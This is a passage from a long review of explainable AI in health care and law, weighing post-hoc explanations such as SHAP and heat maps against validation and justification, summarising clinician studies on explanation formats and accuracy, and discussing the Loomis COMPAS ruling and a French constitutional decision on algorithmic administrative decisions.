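Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations can do harm. Like Rudin, they treat these explanations as simpler imitations of the model, which may give reasons other than the ones behind its prediction. A doctor who reads them gains "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. An explanation may also change when a few pixels in an image change, and it can mislead people investigating a mistake. They conclude that regulators shouldn't make explainability a strict requirement and should put more weight on clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. At the time, the makers of most AI devices cleared in the US had only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a trial.

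The description fits LIME but not counterfactual explanations, which can be checked on the model itself. Babic, Gerke and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs instead of giving them explanations. But a doctor who enters a lower blood pressure reading and sees the diagnosis change has found a counterfactual explanation.

They also make an exception for rationing. To decide which patients get one of a few dialysis machines, they would use a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires everyone to know the rules in advance.

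Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, accepting explanations for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging individual cases. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes their objection as an "interpretability gap". A heat map doesn't show what the model found in the area it highlights, so doctors fill the gap with their own assumptions. For individual cases, Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to rely on validation across as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately.

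Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap mainly affects images. If an explanation lists named features, such as a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether relying on them makes sense. This is a fair limit on the argument, although the data scientists who misread SHAP charts were also looking at named features.

There is some experimental evidence that explanations falsely reassure people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that three versions of SHAP made reviewers more confident without making them reliably more accurate. Evidence about the heat maps themselves is harder to interpret. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that seven methods, tested on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays, did worse than clinicians at picking out signs of disease. But a map can miss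 the disease either because it misrepresents what the model used or because the model was using something else.

Some researchers who develop explanation methods share the worry. Martens and colleagues warn that current explanations may create an "illusion of accountability" while the true reasons for decisions go unexamined. They imagine a model that predicts a defendant has a low risk of reoffending. The explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features, and the judge rejects a plea agreement because of that list.

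They don't want to abandon explanations. They ask researchers to find out what people need from explanations in practice, measure how often and how badly explanations go wrong, and develop ways to detect particular faults. They also support requiring developers of explanation methods to disclose the risks to regulators, because users currently have to check the quality of explanations themselves. They would drop explanations that nobody wants. In one of their examples, a card company spends $1 million a day explaining 100 million unsuspicious transactions at one cent each.

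### What tests can't tell one person

On what Holm calls the "Validation View", a clinician may rely on a black box once it has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. Such tests can find problems that no explanation of a single decision would show. Suppose the lender's model is tested on 1,000 people who would repay a loan and wrongly refuses 130 of them, an error rate of 13%. If it refuses 90 of the 900 people in the majority group and 40 of the 100 in a minority, the error rates are 10% and 40%, even though each refusal might look reasonable by itself.

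Lenders are harder to check than hospitals, however. This lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and it rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. To test its predictions of a 56% risk, it would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default. Babic, Gerke and colleagues aim their argument mainly at health care, partly because medicine has established ways to show that something works without explaining how.

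Even excellent test results describe only groups. If the model is right about people with the refused applicant's record, 56 in 100 would default and 44 would repay, and no test can show which she would do. A test also might not reveal that the missed payments in her file belong to someone else. If one applicant in 200 has a mistake like this in their file, it would affect only 50 people in a test of 10,000, and the model could easily pass. The applicant would then have to catch the mistake herself.

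Holm takes a medical case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor may have good grounds to believe the recommendation if the system has passed its tests, but can't tell her why this treatment is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation isn't enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, though it may be enough for other medical decisions.

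It is less clear that an explanation of the model would help her. Attribution scores for her age and tumour size wouldn't show what she would gain from the larger operation, or whether the gain was worth it to her. She needs medical reasons for the operation, and her doctor might find those without knowing how the model works.

### What moved you and what counts in favour

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that reasons of this kind are what matter to the people a decision affects. They rely on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone.

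In their example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains what he did. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance he had better normative reasons not to donate.

They argue that post-hoc explanations are meant to give a model's motivating reasons but usually fail to do so. A justification needs to give only normative reasons, which people can provide without knowing what happened inside the model. They compare this to an appeal judge, who reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what motivated the decision.

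They apply the idea to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, the hospital would have to weigh his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival against those of other patients. It would also have to look at the whole queue. Suppose 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health are waiting, and the algorithm puts every white patient first. If Tom is Black and in 57th place, it is hard to see what could justify his place.

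Babic, Cohen and Savulescu don't settle whether a fair procedure or a fair outcome matters more, and they expect the answer to vary between fields. They would not let software write the justifications, because facts alone can't determine which values should take priority. They see the strongest case for requiring justifications where decisions are sensitive or resources are scarce, and no sensible case for requiring them for individual trades by an automated trading system.

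They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it. But justification then depends on validation. The lender can defend its refusal by citing a 56% risk only if its model is accurate and the facts in the applicant's file are true.

One of their own examples also shows that understanding a system can help people find its flaws. They imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the system less, so understanding doesn't guarantee trust. But people could find the flaw easily because they could read the system.

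### Good reasons for a forbidden decision

A lender can refuse someone on forbidden grounds and then find respectable reasons in her file. Another lender might use the same formula but add 0.5 to the log-odds of every woman. A woman with a debt ratio of 30%, one missed payment and one year in her job would have a risk of 25% under the original formula and get the loan. With the addition, her risk is 35% and the lender refuses her, citing the missed payment and the short time in her job in its letter. Both facts are true and count against lending to her, but a man with the same file would have been approved. To discover this, someone has to change her sex in the file and run the model again, which means investigating what caused the output.

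Babic, Cohen and Savulescu acknowledge that decision-makers can give false justifications, but argue that a stated reason at least gives others something to challenge. They would also examine outcomes. In another of their examples, a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. That might be because the white patients are sicker, or because the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, which would undermine the policy. The disparity is a reason to investigate, but someone still has to find out how the measure works.

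Reviewing outcomes would probably catch a lender that penalised every woman, but would be less likely to catch one that did so rarely. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, however good the written reasons were, and that a society may want race never to enter into a decision, whatever the consequences. Checking that a model follows such a rule requires finding out what influences its output.

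### The wrong signs in chest X-rays

Explanations have exposed serious faults in models that seemed accurate. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to recent systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they failed in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of these irrelevant cues, including image annotations, image borders, and markers that label the left or right side of the body.

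A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Researchers train a model on 500 X-rays of infected patients from one hospital and 500 of healthy people from another. The two hospitals put the side marker in different corners, so a model that looks only at the marker will classify every new image from them correctly. At a third hospital, which always uses the same corner as the first, it will classify all 1,000 patients as infected even if only 100 are.

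Supporters of validation can point out that testing in a third hospital would also have revealed this fault. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that outside data aren't enough to ensure that a model relies on real signs of disease. If the third hospital X-rayed its infected patients on a separate machine that happened to put the marker in the same corner as at the first hospital, the model would pass there too. And when a model fails, an explanation can suggest what to fix.

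Heat maps don't always give such a clear answer. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, they highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wiring, tubes and annotations. The researchers conclude that the model relied on shortcuts as well as signs of disease, but say the devices and annotations are only "possibly" among those shortcuts. Someone could test this by erasing the wiring from the images and running the model again. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that even a map that fits a doctor's expectations can hide a model's weaknesses.

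A strange pattern isn't always a fault, either. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a more transparent model in which they could correct the effect of asthma. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care.

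Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results can soon go out of date. If an explanation shows that a model relies on the corner of an image, developers can discard the model before anyone pays for a trial.

### Experiments that could decide

To test whether explanations help auditors validate medical models, researchers could plant shortcuts in some models, leave others sound, and ask auditors to find the faulty ones. Half of the auditors would get test results from several hospitals, and the other half would get the same results plus explanations. If the group with explanations found no more of the faulty models, or wrongly rejected more sound ones, explanations would add little to validation. Trials with clinicians can show whether explanations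 improve care.

For individual decisions, researchers could put errors into loan files, then send some refused applicants an explanation of the model's output and others only a justification for the refusal. If both groups found and corrected the same number of errors, applicants would have less need to know what the model did. Researchers could also ask reviewers to identify refusals made on forbidden grounds. Some reviewers would get only the written justifications and outcome statistics, while others could rerun the model. If those who could rerun it did much better, that would be strong evidence against relying on justification alone.

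These experiments can't show whether people have a right to know the real cause of a decision when knowing it would change nothing. Suppose the woman whose log-odds the lender raised by 0.5 because of her sex had enough debt to be refused anyway. In Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's view, the justification is what should matter to her. She might still want to know that the lender counted her sex against her.

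## What clinicians need, and whether explanations improve their decisions

A clinician who receives an AI prediction has to decide whether to accept it, usually while other patients are waiting, and then tell the patient why. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype for monitoring people with heart failure at home. It estimates the risk that a patient is about to deteriorate and alerts the cardiologist when that risk is above 67%. The cardiologist then has to decide whether to call the patient, change the medication or advise a hospital stay. She may like an explanation of the risk estimate, and even understand it, without making a better decision because of it, so researchers have to measure satisfaction, understanding and decision quality separately.

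### What clinicians ask to see

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from medical AI. The professionals care most about explanations of individual outputs, and above all about which features influenced the output and by how much. SHAP provides this, but clinicians also ask for information that attribution scores leave out.

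One thing clinicians need is the normal range for each measurement, because a chart can show that a patient's potassium raised her risk without showing whether her potassium is abnormal. Several of the cardiovascular staff whom Haas and colleagues interviewed also wanted to see how values had changed, because a steep rise can matter more than any single reading. A risk of 83% meant little by itself to one cardiologist, but a tenfold increase would have been a reason to call the patient immediately.

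Clinicians also want to know how uncertain a model's recommendations are. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 health professionals what they expected from a decision tool. Twenty-two wanted this information, and 20 wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation. Some of the clinicians in Liu and colleagues' review asked for similar past cases, or for evidence against a diagnosis as well as for it. In one small survey, paediatricians expected to need similar cases less as they got used to a system, but thought counterevidence and certainty would remain important.

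Others wanted to know where a system gets its information. A link to a treatment guideline would meet that need and give doctors a reason they could repeat to their patients, but it wouldn't show that the model had followed the guideline.

Clinicians' most important request may be for a warning when the model may be unreliable, for example because the patient is unlike those in its training data or because it lacks a crucial fact. Wysocki and colleagues tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. One of their invented patients had received chemotherapy three days earlier and had developed kidney problems as his tumour broke down. He needed to be in hospital, but CORONET recommended sending him home because it assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is. A SHAP chart can't reveal such a gap because it covers only the features the model has.

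Some clinicians in Liu and colleagues' review wanted to look into a model's reasoning only when a result surprised them. Clinicians also wanted advice they could follow. Doctors in small Chinese clinics often ignored a system because it recommended tests and medicines their clinics didn't have, a problem that explaining the model would not have solved.

Patients need even simpler explanations than clinicians do. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that patients respond better to curves than to numbers, and want to know whether they will get better, get worse or stay the same. Four of the 15 interviewees thought they could use a SHAP chart when talking to patients.

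Many of these requests concern the patient rather than the model. A hospital could display normal ranges, trends and guidelines next to the output of a black-box model. This would probably make the output easier to judge, but it wouldn't show how the model produced the output.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Haas and colleagues interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist, and showed them three explanations of the same patient's risk. The patient's file contained seven laboratory values. The first explanation was a SHAP bar chart and the second was a table of three counterfactuals. The third was an "anchor", a short rule whose conditions, when met, almost always keep the prediction the same, whatever the patient's other values are.

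Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. Its average rank was 1.26, compared with 2.20 for the counterfactuals and 2.53 for the anchor. Participants could read the bars in the SHAP chart quickly, and many said the chart matched what they expected. Most found the anchor too simple because it named only two laboratory values, which they already knew were important. Eight wanted to combine several types of explanation, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and the counterfactuals on click.

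The counterfactuals caused the most trouble. Six participants initially read the three rows as measurements of one patient over time rather than as three separate hypothetical changes. Others worried about how a colleague might act on them. One row implied that more haemoglobin would lower the risk, which might prompt an unnecessary blood transfusion. Another changed a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, but doctors can't adjust that marker directly. A refused loan applicant faces the same problems with a counterfactual about missed payments, but a doctor who misreads one could harm someone else.

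The interviews show what these 15 people thought of one example of each format. Haas and colleagues gave them a short introduction to each explanation and didn't test whether the explanations improved their decisions.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared the same three types of explanation in a survey of 39 nurses and physicians. Their model predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw five realistic but synthetic patients, all at high risk, and rated each explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

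| Average rating | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attribution ranked first every time, but all the averages are below 1, the score for "agree somewhat". The ratings also measure how well people thought they understood. Brown and colleagues didn't test that understanding with questions that had right answers.

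The study did measure whether explanations changed which features participants considered important. Before seeing any explanation, participants listed the five features that they thought best showed the patient was in danger, and they could revise the list after each explanation. They made an average of 0.81 changes after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The study did not test whether the revised lists were better. The comparison also favoured attribution, because the attribution charts showed the top five features by attribution plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, which often gave participants more to react to.

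Thirty of the 39 clinicians wanted to see only the few most important features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation. Physicians thought explanations were more important after using them than before, but nurses' views stayed the same. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because physicians do more open-ended diagnosis, while nurses more often follow set protocols that an explanation is unlikely to change.

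The explanations clinicians prefer can also depend on their specialty. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian doctors about predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% and chose a small decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts used by doctors in his field. He and a colleague thought aloud as they worked, and they spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

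Clinicians' own sense of how well they understand an explanation is a poor guide to their actual understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they had understood them. The laypeople in Xuan and colleagues' experiments were similarly overconfident, so medical training doesn't seem to remove the problem.

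### Whether explanations make diagnoses more accurate

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI systems for medical images. The studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported that explanations were understandable, 24 of 33 that they increased trust, and 23 of 34 that decisions improved.

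The last figure is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems, because some studies compared clinicians who had both an AI system and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one result that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prediction. If all 35 read every scan, the prediction added about 45 correct answers out of 875, and the map added seven more, which was not a statistically significant difference.

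The surgeons always saw the map last, so even those seven could have come from looking at the scan again. When the map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The map helped more often than it hurt, but it also led surgeons to abandon some correct answers.

More detail in an AI's output can make clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, some versions of the system also showed maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand than the simplest one, trusted them no more, and made less accurate diagnoses with them.

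Results from working hospitals are rare and conflicting. In one emergency department, 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions for COVID-19 chest X-rays, together with Grad-CAM heat maps, and didn't change their diagnoses. This doesn't show that the heat maps were the problem, since the predictions had no effect either. In a test of a different system at three hospitals, diagnosis improved significantly.

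Treatment decisions show a pattern similar to that for the brain scans. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians the records of 40 patients and asked them to choose insulin doses. The clinicians' doses differed from those recommended by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The total improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the separate improvements from adding the recommended dose and then the explanation were not. Junior clinicians accounted for most of the total improvement.

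Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without the AI to 7.79 with the AI's dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Senior clinicians also became more confident, although their doses hardly improved.

### When the model is wrong

If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will improve their average accuracy. Researchers therefore also have to test explanations on cases where the model is wrong, when a good explanation should make a clinician doubt the output.

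Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the US short case histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. For some patients they saw predictions from a sound model, and for others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that treated obesity as a sign of heart failure. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which should in principle have shown that the biased model was relying on the wrong parts of the image.

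Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 with heat maps. Heat maps may therefore have reduced the biased model's harm by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a small harm to a benefit of seven points.

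| | No AI | AI output | AI output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, correct answers | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin, average error in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Breathing problems, sound model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Breathing problems, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model's output harmed doctors' decisions far more than the explanation could help them. To correct for the bias, a doctor would have had to notice that the heat map highlighted the wrong area, treat this as evidence against the model, and return to her own judgment. Most doctors have little practice at this, and a heat map can't identify obesity as a factor as clearly as a list of features can.

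Other experiments with radiologists had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical scores, did not make them less likely to follow wrong advice. The explanations were drawn by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't account for the result. Another study tracked doctors' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

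The evidence that explanations cause over-reliance is weaker. The ten doctors in Bergomi and colleagues' study agreed with the model's prediction in 86% of cases. The model was wrong in half the cases, so they must have accepted at least 72% of its wrong predictions. But nobody made the same decisions without explanations, so the doctors might have agreed just as often with the prediction alone. They also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have taught them to trust the model. And "wrong" means that the model disagreed with what the hospital had done during the pandemic, when either decision would have been reasonable for some of those patients.

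Wysocki and colleagues showed 23 participants five patients with CORONET's score alone, then five others with a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients' results added. One recommendation in each set was wrong. Fifteen participants followed the wrong recommendation without an explanation, and eleven followed it with one. The explanations may not have caused this difference, because the wrong recommendations were for different patients and the explanations always came second.

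When participants agreed with CORONET, they took a median of 48 seconds without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. When they disagreed, they took 61 seconds without an explanation and 84 with one, although this second difference was not statistically significant. Doctors may stop checking when an explanation fits what they already believe, and think again when it doesn't. The participants may also have worked faster as they got used to the task.

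### Acceptance is not accuracy

Some researchers measure how much clinicians change their minds after receiving advice. Hur and colleagues (2025) did so in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, published in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to prepare for patients who were about to have an operation. The doctors made an estimate, saw the system's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some recommendations came with no explanation, some with a SHAP chart, and some with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. The researchers then calculated

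weight of advice = (final decision − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Doctors were scored on how far they adopted the recommendation, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. They averaged 0.50 when shown the results alone, 0.61 with SHAP, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical text. Trust and satisfaction increased in the same order.

This shows that the text was persuasive. Suppose a surgeon plans to prepare two units of blood, the system recommends four, and she settles on three. Her score is 0.5 whether the patient needs four units or two. If the patient needs two, a more persuasive explanation would have made her mistake bigger. To find out whether the text improves decisions, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and count how often doctors reject them.

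He and colleagues came closer to such a test by changing the explanations but not the recommended doses. Without telling the clinicians, they shuffled the features and their scores in ten cases so that the explanations no longer made medical sense. The explanations then helped clinicians less and made some perform worse, with junior clinicians affected most.

This is good evidence that clinicians don't just respond to the presence of an explanation. It is less clear that the false explanations made them choose worse doses, because the researchers combined dose accuracy and confidence in a single score. A doctor who becomes less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation may be reacting sensibly.

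### Explanations corrected by doctors

He and colleagues' ordinary explanations raise a different problem. Their method resembles SHAP but also scores pairs of features. When they first applied it, some of the results contradicted medical knowledge, so they worked with doctors to write rules that an explanation should respect. The software then searched for the scores that minimised

mismatch with the model's outputs + λ × conflict with the medical rules

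where λ sets how strongly the rules count. If λ is zero, the explanation only has to match the model. As λ increases, the software will accept a worse match with the model in return for an explanation that doctors find more reasonable. The formula therefore trades faithfulness for plausibility.

One patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from six units to three, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. A doctor would take this as a reason to increase the dose. In the original explanation, however, the combination had a negative score, meaning that it had lowered the recommended dose. The researchers treated this as a mistake in the explanation, and after they added a rule, the score became positive.

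But the original score might have been faithful. If the model did lower the dose because blood sugar was rising, the corrected explanation hid a dangerous fault that the first one had shown. Someone could check by changing those two values in the patient's record and running the model again.

With the rules in place, specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. But they compared the explanations with medical guidance rather than with the model, so their ratings are the kind of human judgment that Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a test of faithfulness.

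### Explanations that make doctors compare

Ud Din and colleagues found more encouraging results for explanations that prompt clinicians to weigh alternatives. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians received arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the system's reliability. Both formats were designed to stop people from accepting advice too quickly. Of the six studies that tested safety directly, only these two showed a clear benefit.

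The reviewers think such formats work because doctors have to reason about the case themselves. This is plausible and fits the requests for counterevidence and similar cases, but two studies with 26 participants between them can't settle it. The largest study they cite for this approach had 118 participants, who rated counterfactual images above two kinds of heat map for trust and satisfaction. These participants weren't medical experts, and their ratings don't show whether they would have made better diagnoses. Counterfactual images are also very different from the tables of numbers that confused some of the cardiologists.

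Explanations based on medical concepts have also had some success. Ten radiologists gave poor ratings to heat maps and similar explanations of a model for detecting prostate cancer in MRI scans, mainly because they highlighted the wrong areas. Seven other radiologists did the same kind of task with explanations based on clinical concepts, and their understanding and scoring accuracy improved. The two groups used different systems, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference.

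### What the FDA means by reviewing the basis

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if its recommendations are well explained.

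The FDA's guidance describes what a professional needs for such a review. The software or its labelling should state in plain language what the product is for, which patients it is meant for and what data it needs. It should also summarise how the algorithm works, the data its makers used to develop it and the results of clinical testing. For each patient, it should show the relevant information and point out anything missing or unexpected. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance and became more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The condition about independent review still applies, because it is in the law.

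This list is closer to what clinicians ask for than to SHAP's output. It includes test results, the intended patients and warnings about missing data, but doesn't require an attribution score for each feature. A plain statement that CORONET considers only COVID-19 would have helped more with the chemotherapy patient than any chart of its features.

However, clinicians may not use the information they have. The participants in Wysocki and colleagues' study had each patient's history and test results in front of them, and 15 of the 23 still followed CORONET's advice to send the chemotherapy patient home. They may also lack time. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA said that software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alert that a patient may need intensive care within hours, like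 the one Brown and colleagues studied, would probably fall into this group, even if its explanation were clear.

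## What courts, lawyers and people before the law need

A judge usually has to publish reasons, so that the losing side can challenge them and a higher court can review them. An explanation of an AI output helps a judge only if it can become part of those reasons. This requirement is stricter than in medicine, where the right treatment works even if the clinician can't say why she chose it.

### What counts as a reason in law

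A legal reason states a rule, shows that the facts satisfy it and answers the opposing argument. Suppose a city stops paying housing benefit to any tenant who is away from home for more than 13 weeks, not counting time in hospital. One tenant was away for 16 weeks, six of them in a rehabilitation clinic. If the clinic is a hospital, only ten weeks count and she keeps her benefit.

An official who stops the payments must state the rule, give the dates and say why the clinic isn't a hospital, for instance because no doctor works there. The tenant's lawyer can contest each point by showing that the dates are wrong, proving that a doctor visits daily, or arguing that "hospital" means any place that provides medical care. If a higher court accepts her definition, other tenants who stayed in clinics will benefit too.

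Now suppose software trained on the city's past decisions recommends stopping the payments. It reports an 80% probability that an official would do so, and lists "clinic", "sixteen" and "abroad" as the most influential words in the file. Even if the probability and the list are perfectly faithful to the model, the lawyer can't tell why "clinic" mattered. The model may have learned that clinics aren't hospitals, or that tenants who mention clinics often lose for some unrelated reason, such as missing paperwork. The 80% is based on what officials did in similar cases, and they may have misread the rule every time. Neither the probability nor the list contains an interpretation of the rule that a higher court could correct.

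A percentage can still support a legal reason when the rule concerns the future. When sentencing, judges often have to consider how likely the offender is to commit another crime, and a risk score can be evidence of that. The offender then needs a way to challenge the score, as he could challenge a witness.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, which rates an offender's risk from one to ten on three scales. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

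Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't check how COMPAS worked. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he saw his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He couldn't see how COMPAS weighed the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. Even the lawyers disagreed about whether it counted being male as a risk factor, as Loomis argued, or only compared him with other men, as the state said.

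The court thought it was enough that Loomis could correct the answers and use other evidence to dispute the scores. But correcting an answer doesn't show how it affects the score. If a clerk had counted one arrest twice, Loomis could have had the number of arrests corrected from 12 to 11, but he couldn't have worked out whether this made him a medium risk. An applicant with the lender's points card could work out the effect of a similar correction in her head, because each missed payment is worth two points.

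The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.

Any report with COMPAS scores must now include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warning must also say that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court cited ProPublica's own investigation, which had found that COMPAS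 wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how much to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She called the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the justices' questions about how it worked, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. She also cited a study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did, so the secrecy may not have protected any extra accuracy.

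Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply, as the trial judge's statements show. He cited the risk assessment when he ruled out probation, but later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this claim, although nobody could test it.

### When French authorities must explain

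Secrecy has more serious consequences under French law. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks laws against France's constitution, reviewed a law that lets public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators had asked the council to strike the law down, arguing that officials would be giving up their own judgment and that nobody could know which rules a self-learning algorithm had applied.

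The council upheld the law because it came with safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if asked, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, it can't base the decision on the algorithm alone. The person can appeal, and the official who hears the appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone either. Fully automated decisions also can't use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.

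The authority must also understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled her case. Forteza (2018) had proposed this wording in *Amendement n° CL237* while the law was before parliament. The council concluded that an algorithm that can rewrite its own rules can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority checks and approves the changes. This doesn't rule out machine learning, because developers can train a model once and then leave its weights fixed. But an authority that used a large neural network this way would have to explain in detail how the network handled each person's case.

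"In detail" and "intelligible" come close to requiring that explanations be both faithful and comprehensible, but the council did not say what to do when the two conflict. Its conditions also apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so they may not bind the city if an official glances at the software's recommendation and approves it. They would not have helped Loomis either, because a judge sentenced him.

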